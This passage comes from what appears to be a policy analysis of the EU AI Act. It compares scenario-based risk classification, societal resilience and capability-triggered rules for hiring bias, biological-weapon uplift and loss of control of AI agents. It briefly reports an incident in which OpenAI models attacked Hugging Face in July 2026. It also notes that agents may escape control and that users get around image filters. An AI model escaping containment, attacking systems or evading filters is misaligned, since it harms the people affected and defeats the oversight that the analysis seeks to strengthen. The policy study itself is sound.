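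The formula makes the official's reasoning visible and so easier to challenge. But one subjective score can decide the outcome, and two authorities could easily choose different scores. Novelli and colleagues propose that EU lawmakers set the main factors and weights, and that national authorities assess particular cases under EU supervision. They accept that this would complicate the Act and could lead to some variation between countries.

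Novelli and colleagues see scenarios as the only way to regulate general-purpose AI in detail without treating every system alike. The method works best when somebody can describe the situation in advance. Regulators could use it to reclassify the office agent when the agent gained access to the payroll, but they would not learn that the underlying model could help make a weapon unless someone had thought of that scenario and tested for it. Scenario analysis is therefore better for refining the high-risk list than for replacing capability tests.

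### Institutional reform and resilience

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, would put less emphasis on controlling models. They consider AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think people and organisations will adapt more slowly, which will limit how fast AI has its effects. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. In that case, a rule that binds a few developers would protect the public only until somebody else released a similar model.

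They want a broad set of defences and call resilience the "most neglected component". Resilience is society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. For cyberattacks, it could mean repairing software faster, and for biological weapons, detecting outbreaks earlier. These measures work against any attacker, whichever model they used.

Kapoor and colleagues also want institutions to change. Patients gain little from faster AI drug discovery if clinical trials still take years, so the researchers would ask whether trials could safely be made quicker. They criticise people who treat slowing AI as the main way to keep society safe, and people who defend existing professions and rules for their own sake, for example by resisting self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

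Most tests use tasks whose results are easy to check, and Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI performance on these tasks and on open-ended work. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the results. A model could therefore reach a legal capability threshold on a benchmark and still fail at the messy work of growing and spreading a pathogen. That is a good reason to base thresholds on realistic studies with people.

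Resilience is valuable whatever lawmakers decide about models, but it takes time to build. AI already finds software flaws far faster than they are fixed, and building a vaccine factory takes longer than installing a software update. Safeguards on the most capable models can delay an attack while defenders catch up. Relying on resilience alone is hardest to justify for loss of control, because society would have to recover from a failure with no limit set in advance.

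### Three cases under Wang and colleagues' conditions

Wang and colleagues accept technical triggers only as a last resort, and they count capability benchmarks among them, along with compute. Their three conditions give different results for three dangers:

| Condition | Biased hiring | Help with biological weapons | Loss of control of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules about use are impractical | No, because an authority can test the hiring tool | Partly, because attackers ignore stated uses but still need materials | Yes, because an agent may escape before anyone has a use for it |
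| The danger is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology | Serious for applicants, but a simple formula can be just as biased | Severe, with mixed but growing evidence that models help | Severe and attributable, with smaller incidents already on record |
| Benefits exceed harms | Unlikely, because the rule would cover many models nobody uses for hiring | Yes for a narrow rule, no for a ban on biology questions | Yes for containment and monitoring, less clear for a ban on agents |
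| Result | Fails | Passes for a narrow rule | Passes for containment and monitoring |

Biological weapons are the hardest case. Wang and colleagues recommend following the whole "risk chain", from an attacker's intention to the spread of the pathogen. Governments can screen DNA orders, license laboratories and control dangerous materials. These measures work whether the attacker learned from a model or a textbook, so rules that don't target AI are still practical for part of the chain.

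Wang and colleagues describe three ways AI could weaken these barriers. It could combine several steps into one, find a method that uses uncontrolled materials, or make the work faster and cheaper. Controls on materials provide little protection against a method that avoids those materials, but a capability test could reveal a model's ability to find one before the model is released. Wang and colleagues also distinguish helping novices from designing deadlier pathogens. Restricting detailed instructions for novices would do little harm to science, but restricting advanced design tools could hold back vaccine research, so a rule for those tools would need stronger evidence to meet the third condition.

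The case for a capability-based rule is clearer for loss of control, because harm can occur without anyone choosing a harmful use. No rule about hiring, lending or medicine would have applied when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The incident makes a permanent loss of control plausible enough to justify secure testing, monitoring and prompt reporting, though it does not show that such a loss is likely. It is weaker evidence for a general ban, which would also remove many useful agents.

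Wang and colleagues also mention a less extreme case that might pass, a required filter that stops image generators from producing intimate images of real people, although users have often found ways around existing filters.

### What the EU could do under its existing powers

The Commission can make part of the change without new legislation. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes an explicit mandate to amend the compute threshold and adopt capability benchmarks that trigger the presumption of systemic risk. Other proposals would go beyond the present Act:

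| Change | Possible under the present Act? |
|---|---|
| Duties triggered by capability benchmarks | Yes, for general-purpose models |
| Tests of an agent's whole series of actions | Yes, through the Code of Practice and technical standards, though both are voluntary |
| Approval before training or release | No |
| A ban on a named capability | No, Parliament and the Council would have to amend Article 5 |
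| Compulsory embedded evaluators | Probably not, though the Commission can appoint experts to evaluate a model |
| Classification of each scenario | Only in part, because the Commission can add or remove listed uses but authorities cannot assign risk levels case by case |

Even the power to adopt benchmarks may be limited, because the Act ties systemic risk to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. If a weapons benchmark had a fixed pass mark, a model that passed it in 2027 could be far behind the best models by 2030. The model would be as dangerous as before, but its provider could argue that it no longer had "high-impact capabilities". The Commission could respond by designating the model for its equivalent impact, and the Court of Justice might have to settle the dispute. Amending the Act would be a safer way to set a permanent threshold based on a named danger.

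The limit is clearer for specialised models such as ESM3. If a model does not count as general-purpose, a delegated act cannot bring it under the chapter, however well it scores on a weapons benchmark.

Duties during internal use depend on how courts interpret the exemption for research and testing. If the exemption covers the incidents of July 2026, only Parliament and the Council can narrow it.
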